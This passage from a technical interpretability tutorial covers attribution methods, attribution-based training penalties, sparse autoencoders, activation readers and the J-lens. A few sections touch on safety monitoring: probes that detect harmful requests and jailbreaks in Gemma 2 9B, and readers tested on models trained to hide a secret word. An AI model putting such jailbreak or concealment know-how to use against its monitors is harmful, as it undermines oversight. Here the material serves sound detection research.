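All three results are calculated correctly, but they measure different things. The gradient measures the effect of small changes, integrated gradients identify the colour that limits the score as both increase together, and Shapley values reflect that neither colour raises the score alone. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar example and say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

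The scores from integrated gradients and Shapley values add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. For integrated gradients, this follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, programs approximate the integral by averaging the gradients at 20 to 300 points along the line. Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for images, because n variables have n! orders and even a 100 × 100 image has 10,000 pixels. SHAP, a popular family of methods, approximates them.

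The straight-line path used by integrated gradients is also a choice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces it with another path, which preserves completeness but may give different scores to two variables with identical roles. The 2017 paper that introduced integrated gradients argued that only the straight line satisfies its axioms. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) point to published counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and prove new versions with different sets of axioms.

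### How the baseline changes the answer

The scores for the same colour, (0.8, 1), depend on what we compare it with.

| Baseline (r, b) | Change in score | Integrated gradients (red, blue) | Shapley values (red, blue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0.4 | (0.4, 0) | (0.2, 0.2) |
| Pure red (1, 0) | 0.4 | (0, 0.4) | (0, 0.4) |
| Pure blue (0, 1) | 0.4 | (0.4, 0) | (0.4, 0) |
| Magenta (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

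A feature's attribution depends on the reference point. For example, a purple colour is purple because of its blue when compared with pure red, but because of its red when compared with pure blue. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore treats the reference point, the path and the meaning of a variable's "absence" as parts of a method's definition.

With a black baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for any black pixel in an image, so the pixel gets no credit even if the network recognises an animal by its black stripes. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) avoids choosing a single baseline. Its method, expected gradients, uses many training examples as baselines and averages the results. If the four baselines in the table were equally likely, red would get 0.2 and blue 0.1.

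### From inputs to latent variables

The same formulas work for latent variables if we treat the latent vector h as the input and the rest of the network as the function. But the coordinates of h may be arbitrary, in which case their scores are arbitrary too.

Suppose the latent vector is (r, b) and the rest of the network computes r + b. For the colour (0.8, 1) and a baseline of zero, both integrated gradients and Shapley values attribute 0.8 to the first coordinate and 1 to the second. After the 45-degree rotation from earlier, the second coordinate is z₂ = (r + b)/√2, so the output is √2·z₂. Both methods now attribute all 1.8 to z₂ and nothing to z₁, although the network's outputs haven't changed and both sets of attributions satisfy completeness.

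The score of 1.8 also doesn't indicate what z₂ means. In a photograph, a person can see that the highlighted pixels show an ear, but a latent variable has to be interpreted by other means, such as dataset examples or interventions.

One solution is to choose a direction with a known meaning and measure its effect. Been Kim and colleagues (2018) did this in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, which introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). To test whether stripes matter to a classifier's zebra score, a researcher

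1. collects pictures of stripes and random pictures, and records their latent vectors at one layer;
2. trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups, and takes the direction v perpendicular to its boundary;
3. computes the directional derivative S(x) = ∇ₕF · v for many pictures of zebras;
4. reports the share of zebras for which S(x) is positive.

If the gradient of the zebra score at some latent vector is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, −0.8), then S is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so a small step along v, towards stripes, raises the score. The researcher repeats the test with directions learned from random pictures, because an arbitrary direction can also give a high share of positive values.

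TCAV counts only the sign of S, so a class in which every S is 0.001 gets the same score of 100% as one in which every S is 10. The direction may also capture something else that appears with stripes in the example pictures. Like any gradient, S describes only the effect of small changes.

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, extend the idea to connections between learned features. The method approximates a language model's MLP layers with a second model built from such features, which the next section explains. It holds attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values recorded for one prompt, so each feature's input becomes a weighted sum of earlier features' activations, plus error terms for whatever the second model fails to reproduce. An earlier feature with an activation of 3 and a connection weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5. With a baseline of zero,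 all the methods here that satisfy completeness would give that number, because the sum is linear.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The attribution graph led from features for Dallas through features for Texas to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The intervention is better evidence than the graph alone because it tests the original model. The graph doesn't show why attention moved information where it did, since the method holds attention fixed, and its labels are human interpretations.

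### Tests with random weights and random labels

A simple edge detector can outline the object in a photograph without using the network, so an attribution map that does the same can look convincing without showing what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests. The first replaced a trained network's weights with random values, starting at the output and working backwards. The second trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change in both tests.

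The maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which scores regions of an image using the last convolutional layer, changed when layers were given random weights. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, produced nearly the same maps however many layers were random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several groups of layers had random weights, but the signs of the scores were scrambled, and their rank correlation with the original scores fell to about zero almost immediately.

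The input's outline stays visible even with random weights because the method multiplies by the input. For example, with a black baseline and four pixels (0, 0, 1, 1), a linear network with weights (2, −1, 0.5, −3) gives scores of (0, 0, 0.5, −3). Random weights of (−1, 4, −2, 1) give (0, 0, −2, 1). Although the two sets of weights are unrelated, both maps highlight the same two pixels if we ignore the signs.

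*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the random-weight test depends on the data. Its modified tests used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the right object and passed. So failing the original test doesn't prove that a method is useless for every task. Passing it shows only that the map depends on the weights, and a wrong explanation can also depend on them.

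### What completeness can't guarantee

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if they changed one variable. For example, someone denied a loan by a model may want to know whether a higher credit score would help. Completeness doesn't ensure that attributions can answer this, because it concerns the whole change from the baseline to the input.

Two models each take a single variable x, with the baseline at 0 and the input at 1. The first is f(x) = x. The second, g, rises with a slope of 3 until it reaches 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls with a slope of −1. Both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so every complete method gives x a score of 1 in both. But increasing x from 1 raises the output of f and lowers that of g.

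Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this idea into a general theorem. It covers every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of one variable each, every variable gets the score it would get from its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP qualify. The theorem has two further conditions:

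- The variable can take a continuous range of values around the input, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any of the ways under consideration near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks meet this condition.

A rule might use the attribution to decide which of two behaviours a model has, such as "rises" or "falls". The theorem implies that the rule's worst-case chances of recognising each behaviour add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves (0.5 + 0.5).

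The theorem concerns guarantees, so attributions can still work well for particular networks. They are correct for linear models. Training might also make attributions reliable by giving networks structure that the theorem does not assume. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They varied one input variable by up to 10% of its range and compared the real change in output with the change inferred from the attribution. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Simpler local methods, including the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The networks were small, but the results are evidence against relying on training to make attributions reliable.

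The alternative they recommend is to change the variable and run the model again. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and we want to know whether moving one variable by up to 0.05 can change the output by at least 0.01. By their formula, n random trials detect such a change with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2 × 0.01/0.05)ⁿ

Five trials give 92%, with no false alarms. For ten variables together, exceeding 90% takes about 20,000 trials, because the number of trials required grows exponentially with the number of variables.

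Correlated variables cause separate difficulties. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) finds that the SHAP ranking of two correlated variables with equal effects flips about half the time. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual variables can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated variables, while scores for whole groups can succeed. Group scores therefore offer an alternative, but this result doesn't refute the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which rests on different assumptions.

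### Penalising gradients on irrelevant inputs

If an attribution reveals that a network relies on the wrong thing, a loss term can discourage it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had an annotator mark irrelevant inputs and penalised the gradients there:

L = −Σ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σ (Aₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual classification loss, where y is the correct label and ŷ is the predicted probability of each class k. Aₙd is 1 if variable d is irrelevant for example n and 0 otherwise. The last term is an ordinary penalty on large weights θ. With λ₁ = 1,000, the value Ross and colleagues used most often, a gradient of 0.03 at a pixel marked irrelevant adds 0.9 to the loss.

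One test of the loss used handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. In the training images, the patch's shade revealed the digit, and in the test images it was random. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% on the test images. When the annotations marked the patches as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on digits without patches.

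A second test used a breast cancer dataset with four measurements of iris flowers added so that they helped predict the label. Removing the flower measurements from the test data reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%. A network trained with the penalty was almost equally accurate with or without them.

The annotations needn't cover every example. Either of two rules could classify a dataset of tiny coloured images, and a network always learned the rule about the corners. Marking the corners in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, made it learn the other rule. Fifty marked images were enough if every training step included some of them. Ross and colleagues also tried a method without annotations. They trained a network, then trained again while penalising reliance on the inputs with the largest gradients. One repetition was enough to stop the network relying on the grey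 patches, although networks from later repetitions sometimes used them again.

This approach works best when each input variable has a fixed meaning. Irrelevant pixels are hard to mark in photographs where the object can appear anywhere. The penalty can also miss a feature that the model relies on. In the purple score example, both gradients of f are zero at (0.8, 1), so marking red as irrelevant would add nothing to the loss, even though removing the red would lower the score from 0.4 to 0.

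### Penalising attributions from many baselines

Erion and colleagues argue that gradient penalties often change a network only near its training examples and leave its underlying decisions alone. They replace the gradient with expected gradients and allow any differentiable penalty Ω on the resulting scores φ:

L = L_task + λ · Ω(φ)

φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

The average is over random training examples x′ and random values of α between 0 and 1. One random pair per training step is enough, because the errors average out over many steps. Penalising ordinary integrated gradients can make training up to 30 times slower.

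Such a penalty can express preferences about how scores relate to one another, without a target for each variable. Erion and colleagues tried three.

A smoothness penalty for images adds up the absolute differences between the attribution scores of neighbouring pixels. A row of scores (0.4, 0, 0.4, 0) gets a penalty of 1.2, while (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), which has the same sum, gets none. Training with this penalty on small colour photographs made the attribution maps smoother and the network more than twice as accurate as an ordinary one on images with heavy noise. However, accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 85%. A weaker penalty lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point but gave only modest robustness.

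A penalty can encourage a model to give related genes similar attribution scores. In a task predicting how leukaemia patients' cells respond to drugs, such a penalty, based on a map of gene interactions, reduced the prediction error. It gave no improvement with a randomised map, and didn't significantly help when applied to plain gradients.

One penalty trains a model to rely on few variables. It equals −2G, where G is the Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality) of the variables' average absolute attribution scores. The penalty is −1.5 for scores of (1, 0, 0, 0) and 0 for four equal scores. In a test using 200 random samples of 100 patients, models trained with this penalty predicted ten-year survival more accurately than the alternatives and relied on fewer variables.

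These comparisons support the claim that expected gradients are a better training target than plain gradients, at least in small networks. But expected gradients are complete and linear, so the impossibility theorem also applies to them. A zero score for one input can be misleading. For the linear model F = wx, the score is w times the difference between x and its average, so an average input scores zero however large w is. Penalising the scores over a whole dataset largely avoids this particular problem, because most inputs aren't average.

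### Training on masked inputs

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, need no annotations. At each step, they find the k input variables with the lowest gradients, replace them and require the network to give nearly the same answer:

L = L_task + λ · KL(F(x) ‖ F(x̃))

Here x̃ is the input after masking, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Masking replaces the chosen pixels in an image with random values, and each unimportant word in a text with a neighbouring important word.

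To evaluate the explanations for text, Ismail and colleagues measured how far the predicted probability fell when they removed the highest-scoring words, and how far it fell when they kept only those words. A good explanation should give a large fall in the first case and a small one in the second. The table shows their results for integrated gradients.

| Task | Words removed, ordinary | Words removed, guided | Only those words kept, ordinary | Only those words kept, guided |
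|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 0.265 | 0.306 | 0.054 | 0.002 |
| Checking facts | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Comparing sentences | 0.099 | 0.104 | 0.461 | 0.419 |

The improvement is clear only for movie reviews. In sentence comparison, keeping randomly chosen words preserved the prediction better (a fall of only 0.366) than keeping the highest-scoring ones. On artificial time series, the method helped convolutional networks but often made the scores slightly worse for transformers.

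The test that keeps only the top-scoring words also resembles the training objective. Training teaches the network to give the same answer when low-gradient words are removed, and the test removes low-scoring words. A better result may therefore show only that the network has learned to cope with missing words, not that the explanations of complete texts have improved.

Guided training doubled memory use. For one image network, it increased the time for each pass through the data from 24 to 75 seconds, and total training time from 47 minutes to about two and a half hours.

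### Penalising the size of an imitating tree

A list of important variables doesn't let a person work out the network's answer. A small decision tree does, because the person only has to follow a few yes-or-no questions. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, therefore train networks that a small tree can imitate:

L = L_task + λ · Ω(W)

Ω(W) is the average number of questions per input in a decision tree fitted to the predictions of a network with weights W. If the tree uses one question for 60% of inputs and two for the rest, Ω(W) is 1.4.

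Fitting a tree involves discrete choices, so Ω has no useful gradient. Wu and colleagues train a small second network, Ω̂, to estimate the path length from the main network's weights, and use its gradient instead. They typically collect 50 or 100 pairs of weights and true path lengths during training, and keep updating Ω̂ as the main network changes.

In a demonstration, Wu and colleagues sampled 500 points in a square, labelled each by whether it lay above a parabola, and flipped 10% of the labels near the boundary. Networks trained with ordinary penalties on large weights never had both a short path and good predictions, at any value of λ. The tree penalty achieved both by replacing the curve with a few horizontal and vertical steps. Wu and colleagues also report that their regularised networks were noticeably more accurate than decision trees trained directly on the data, including in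 tasks related to treating sepsis and HIV.

A single decision tree may approximate a complicated network poorly, so Wu and Parbhoo (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, allow separate trees for regions that people define in advance. Even then, a short path is useful only if the tree usually agrees with the network, and that agreement has to be measured separately. A tree that splits on individual pixels would be hard to understand even if it were short.

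### Whether a cleaner map means a changed computation

A gradient depends only on the function a network computes, so a different gradient map means the function has changed, though perhaps only slightly. For example, adding 0.001·sin(1000x) to an output changes the output by at most 0.001 but can change its gradient by as much as 1. Training that removed this ripple would make the map much cleaner while barely changing any prediction.

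We have to alter the input and observe the output to detect a larger change. The grey patches and the iris measurements are the best examples, because the penalised networks stopped depending on information that had misled the ordinary ones. The gene experiment is also good evidence, because the benefit disappeared when the map was randomised. The photographs are harder to interpret. Accuracy fell by eight percentage points, which rules out a negligible change, but we would also expect a smoother function to be robust to noise, whether or not the network relies more on the object.

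Even if a penalty does change the function a network computes, the latent space may not become easier to read. All the penalties in this section depend only on the function from input to output, so they are equal for two networks that compute the same function but have latent spaces rotated relative to each other. They can discourage a network from using a grey patch, but making it store redness in one coordinate requires a loss that acts on the latent vectors.

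## Reading latent vectors with a second trained model

Researchers can record a network's latent vectors and train a second model to convert them into a form that people can understand. The loss updates only the second model, and the original network stays frozen. The most common type of second model is the sparse autoencoder, which expresses each vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Other types produce named factors, single concept directions or whole sentences.

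### How a sparse autoencoder works

The colour autoencoder squeezed its input into fewer numbers. A sparse autoencoder instead expands a latent vector x into a much longer code f, in which most of the numbers are zero:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction, and together the columns form a dictionary. The number fᵢ is the amount of direction i in the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises the average of

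‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the values in the code. The columns usually have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the columns, without making the code any sparser.

This loss adjusts only the autoencoder's own weights. The network's latent space stays exactly as it was.

We can decompose one vector by hand. In the colour encoder, red, orange and blue had the latent vectors (4, 3), (3, 4) and (3, −4). Dividing each by its length gives a dictionary of three directions: red (0.8, 0.6), orange (0.6, 0.8) and blue (0.6, −0.8). Magenta has the latent vector (7, −1), and at least two codes reproduce it:

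| Code (red, orange, blue) | Reconstruction | Sum of the code |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 5) | (7, −1) | 10 |
| (0, 5.21, 6.46) | (7, −1) | 11.67 |

The penalty favours the first, which describes magenta as red plus blue, but it also makes the values slightly too small. With λ = 0.2, the exact code has a loss of 2.00, while (4.9, 0, 4.9) has a loss of 1.98. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues proposed a design that reduces such side effects.

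The TopK variant drops the penalty, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Suppose the encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction. Magenta then scores 5 for red, 3.4 for orange and 5 for blue, so k = 2 gives the exact code, with no shrinkage. But orange scores 4.8 for red, 5 for orange and −1.4 for blue, so k = 2 would wrongly add a large amount of red.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that neither version rewards readable directions. People or language models label the directions afterwards, usually from dataset examples, which have the drawbacks described earlier.

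Sparsity can also favour the wrong level of detail. If we add a direction for magenta to the dictionary, the code for magenta becomes a single value of 7.07, which has a lower penalty than red plus blue. This lowers the loss even if the network handles the two colours separately. Similarly, a direction for "lion" can replace the one for words beginning with L whenever the word is "lion", which leaves unexplained gaps in where the more general direction is active. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes that reconstruction alone can't separate two features that always occur together.

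### From early successes to disagreeing dictionaries

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer model. Their rater gave the directions it found a median interpretability score of 12 out of 14, compared with 0 for the model's neurons. In 2024, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. One direction in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model describe itself as the bridge. These early results showed that a dictionary could contain readable directions that affect a large model's output. Some researchers also hoped to get a complete list of the features a network uses.

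If such a list exists and sparse autoencoders find it, two autoencoders trained on the same vectors should find the same directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 directions each on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the directions one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder weights gave the same match, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

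Only 42% of the directions were shared. After nine runs, about 35% of a typical dictionary's directions appeared in none of the others. Two dictionaries of 131,000 directions, trained in separate runs on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. The shared fraction was higher for autoencoders trained with the L1 penalty than for TopK ones, and lower for larger dictionaries.

Some directions that appeared in only one run were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would activate. The closest direction in the other run responded to fragments of words. So a single run misses readable directions that another would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a latent space, but not a list of the features the network uses.

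Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial vectors built from known features (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). They report that three of four current designs recovered only 7–9% of these features, even though the reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. Artificial data may differ from a language model's vectors in important ways, but the result shows that a fairly good reconstruction can come from mostly wrong directions.

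### A practical test at Google DeepMind

An incorrect dictionary might still be useful. In a 2025 progress report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests to a chat model, Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on other datasets with new jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply). Some prompts only looked harmful, such as those asking the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

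They expected a classifier with access to only a few dictionary directions to ignore accidental patterns and cope better with the new prompts. The opposite happened:

- A linear probe on the original latent vectors was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts.
- A classifier using one dictionary direction couldn't fit the training data.
- A classifier using about 20 directions did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on the new ones. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.
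- A linear probe trained on the reconstructions x̂ was also significantly worse on the new prompts.

The last result suggests that the autoencoder discarded information about harmful intent. Smith and colleagues don't know why the dictionary lacked a good direction for it. Perhaps the model doesn't represent harmful intent as a single concept, and the probe combines many other concepts. The researchers made work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing this project and negative results from other groups.

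One of those groups, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that adding sparse autoencoders to a set of simpler probing methods didn't consistently improve performance. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe repeatedly seeing promising gains disappear once they found a strong simple method to compare against.

### Covering a curve in pieces

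*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* partly defends sparse autoencoders on geometric grounds. If a network stores weekdays or years along a curve, a dictionary of straight directions can still reconstruct the curve, but different directions may each cover only part of it.

For example, suppose the seven weekdays are evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. Four directions (up, down, left and right) can reproduce every point on the circle exactly, but the entries in each day's code then add up to 1.27 on average. With one direction per weekday, they add up to 1. The L1 penalty therefore favours a separate direction for each day, although the resulting list of directions doesn't show that the days form a circle.

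The paper tested five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Each explained more than 85% of the variance, but spread every curve over many more directions than the curve has dimensions. On the curve for calendar years, some directions responded to the last digit and others to the decade. Two autoencoders can divide the same curve at different places, which would explain some of the disagreement between training runs. Strengthening one direction can push a vector off the curve, which would explain why attempts to control a model this way often fail.

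On this view, many negative results arise because people read dictionaries one direction at a time. The paper proposes looking for groups of directions that tend to activate together or to exclude one another. In one dictionary, this recovered known groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and revealed a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. But many directions belong partly to several curves, so the paper describes the grouping as an unreliable workaround. This defence also means accepting that a single entry may have no clear meaning, although the main attraction of a dictionary was that each entry would have one.

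Another defence of sparse autoencoders is that they are tools for discovery. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Peng and colleagues whose title recommends using them to discover unknown concepts, "not to act on known concepts". A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only what someone already thought to look for. Smith and colleagues found their dictionary useful for discovering accidental formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, such as closing brackets, which they then removed. Kantamneni and colleagues also found such problems using simpler methods, but neither group rules out that sparse autoencoders will be useful for other tasks.

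### Translating into concepts chosen in advance

When researchers know which concepts they want, they can train a reader with examples of them. Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, translate a latent vector z into several blocks of numbers:

T(z) = (z̃₀, z̃₁, …, z̃_K)

One block might encode an object's colour and another its shape, while z̃₀ holds whatever the other blocks don't encode. T is an invertible network, so T⁻¹ recovers z exactly. A typical step splits the vector into parts u and v, keeps u unchanged and replaces v with v·exp(s(u)) + t(u), where s and t are small networks. Since u is unchanged, we can recompute s(u) and t(u) and undo the step.

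Training uses pairs of inputs, a and b, that share a property. For the block F assigned to that property, the loss contains

‖z̃_F(b) − σ z̃_F(a)‖² / (1 − σ²)

If σ = 0.9 and a has the value 1, this term is 0.05 when b has the value 0.8 and 19 when b has the value −1. Other terms push the blocks towards independent normal distributions and prevent T from shrinking everything to a point. A user can then change one block, apply T⁻¹ and pass the result to the rest of the original network. T preserves all the information, but much of it may end up in z̃₀, where it is no easier to read than before.

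Recursive feature machines look for a single concept direction. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) gives the procedure:

1. Collect latent vectors and label each with the strength of the concept.
2. Fit a smooth predictor g of the labels, using kernel regression.
3. Average the matrix ∇g(x)∇g(x)ᵀ over the data, where ∇g is the predictor's gradient.
4. Use the square root of that matrix to stretch the data along the directions that affect the prediction, and repeat.

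The concept vector is the top eigenvector of the final matrix. Suppose the gradients at two points are (3, 4) and (−3, −4). Their average is zero, but the average of their outer products is [[9, 12], [12, 16]], whose top eigenvector is (0.6, 0.8). The matrix therefore keeps a direction even when the concept's strength rises along it in one place and falls in another. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) chooses it by correlation with the labels. Adding the vector to a latent vector can steer a model, and projecting onto it can detect the concept. Like a probe, the method finds only concepts that someone has labelled.

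### Readers that answer in words

A language model can also be trained to read latent vectors. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a model that receives a question in ordinary text, with latent vectors from another model inserted at placeholder positions. It is trained on questions with known answers, such as which words came before or after the position a vector was taken from. The tests included reading vectors from models trained to hide a secret word. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) warns that such reader models can have blind spots for particular concepts, so an answer that omits a concept is weak evidence that the vectors don't encode it.

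*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that doesn't need questions with known answers. One copy of the model turns a latent vector h into a short description, and a second copy turns the description back into a vector ĥ. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖². Gradients can't pass through a choice of words, so the describing model is trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded for descriptions that lead to good reconstructions.

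Šekrst and Geld report that the descriptions for three Claude models preserved about 60–80% of the variance at one layer. In one example, the description of a latent vector at the end of a couplet's first line mentioned a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse", converted both descriptions into vectors and added the difference to the model's latent vector. The model then ended the second line with "mouse" about half the time.

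A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. If the first copy wrote "Tuesday" for every red object and the second turned "Tuesday" back into the vector for red, the reconstruction error would be zero. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start training from ordinary summaries and penalise departures from that writing style, which makes such a code less likely but doesn't check whether the descriptions are true. A description can also identify a vector without describing what it represents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions identified the right vector among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes were still better than the reader at classifying the same vectors.

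Editing a description and observing the model, as in the rhyme experiment, gives better evidence. Šekrst and Geld argue that even this shows only that the vector affects the output, not whether words such as "plan" or "belief" describe it correctly.

### The J-lens

The J-lens needs no training. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compute how a small change to a latent vector would, on average, affect the words that the model produces then or later. For each layer, they average a table of derivatives over 1,000 texts:

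J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the residual stream at position t in that layer, and h_final(t′) is the final residual stream at the same position or a later one. The lens multiplies a latent vector by J and then applies the model's usual last step, W_U, which gives every token a score:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

An older method, the logit lens, leaves J out. Suppose the final vector's two coordinates are the output scores for "spider" and "ant", in that order, and the later layers swap them on average. For h = (1, 3), the logit lens ranks "ant" first. The J-lens computes J h = (3, 1) and ranks "spider" first, which matches the later layers' average effect.

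Each row of W_U J is the J-lens vector for one token. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of all weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, typically up to 25, with non-negative weights. In the layers they studied, the J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variance.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" component for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the intended answer on 70% of 50 similar questions.

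The vectors are derived from effects on words, so their influence on what the model reports is unsurprising. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also obtained concept vectors by other means, split each into a J-space part and a remainder, and swapped the two parts separately.

| Part swapped | Naming an item the model had chosen: target in the top five answers | Two-step questions: intended answer came first |
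|---|---|---|
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |

In the first test, the J-space part contained only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance. In the second, holding the relevant J-space values fixed reduced the remainder's success rate to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect passed through the J-space.

Other tasks hardly depended on the J-space. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" made the model name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for an author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the strongest J-space components reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero in the most severe version, but barely affected sentiment classification.

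Gurnee and colleagues compare this pattern with a theory of conscious access in humans, but they take no position on whether models have experiences. The lens gives only single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and its readings are mostly meaningless in the first third of the layers. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) has since applied the lens to vision models and found that their J-spaces approximately match those of language models after a rotation.

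### What a clear reading can leave out

Reconstruction scores measure how much of the variance a reader keeps, but as with PCA, a high-variance direction may have little effect on the output. Suppose a network's latent vectors are (10a, b), where a and b are independently 1 or −1, and its output depends only on b. A reader that recovers only a explains 99% of the variance but provides no information about the network's output.

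In the J-lens experiments, a component with less than a tenth of a concept vector's variance had most of the effect on what the model reported. So the 20–40% of variance that natural language autoencoders miss could matter a great deal or very little. Researchers can find out by running the network on the reconstruction alone and seeing which outputs change. They should do this on the inputs they care about, not just on ordinary text.

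The part of the representation outside the J-space also affects the model's output. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke lines at about the right place, which requires tracking the number of characters. Numbers almost never appeared in the J-lens during this task, and swapping the J-lens values for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the character count directly, numbers appeared in the J-lens and the same swap changed the answer. Someone relying on the J-lens during the first task would have wrongly concluded that the model wasn't counting characters.

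## Losses that make latent variables statistically independent

Researchers can add a loss that shapes the latent space during training, instead of training a second model to interpret it afterwards. One long-standing idea is to make the latent variables statistically independent. Images often vary in a few separate ways, such as an object's colour, size and position. If these factors vary independently in the data, independent latent variables might each encode one factor. The representation would then be disentangled, and people could interpret it one variable at a time.

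### The variational autoencoder and β-VAE

Most of these losses build on the variational autoencoder (VAE). For each latent variable, its encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ instead of a single number. The network draws a random value from that normal distribution, and the decoder reconstructs the input from the values drawn. The loss is

L = −log p(x|z) + KL(q(z|x) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution for the input x, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far it is from a standard Gaussian, in which all the variables are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. For one latent variable, this divergence is

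½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

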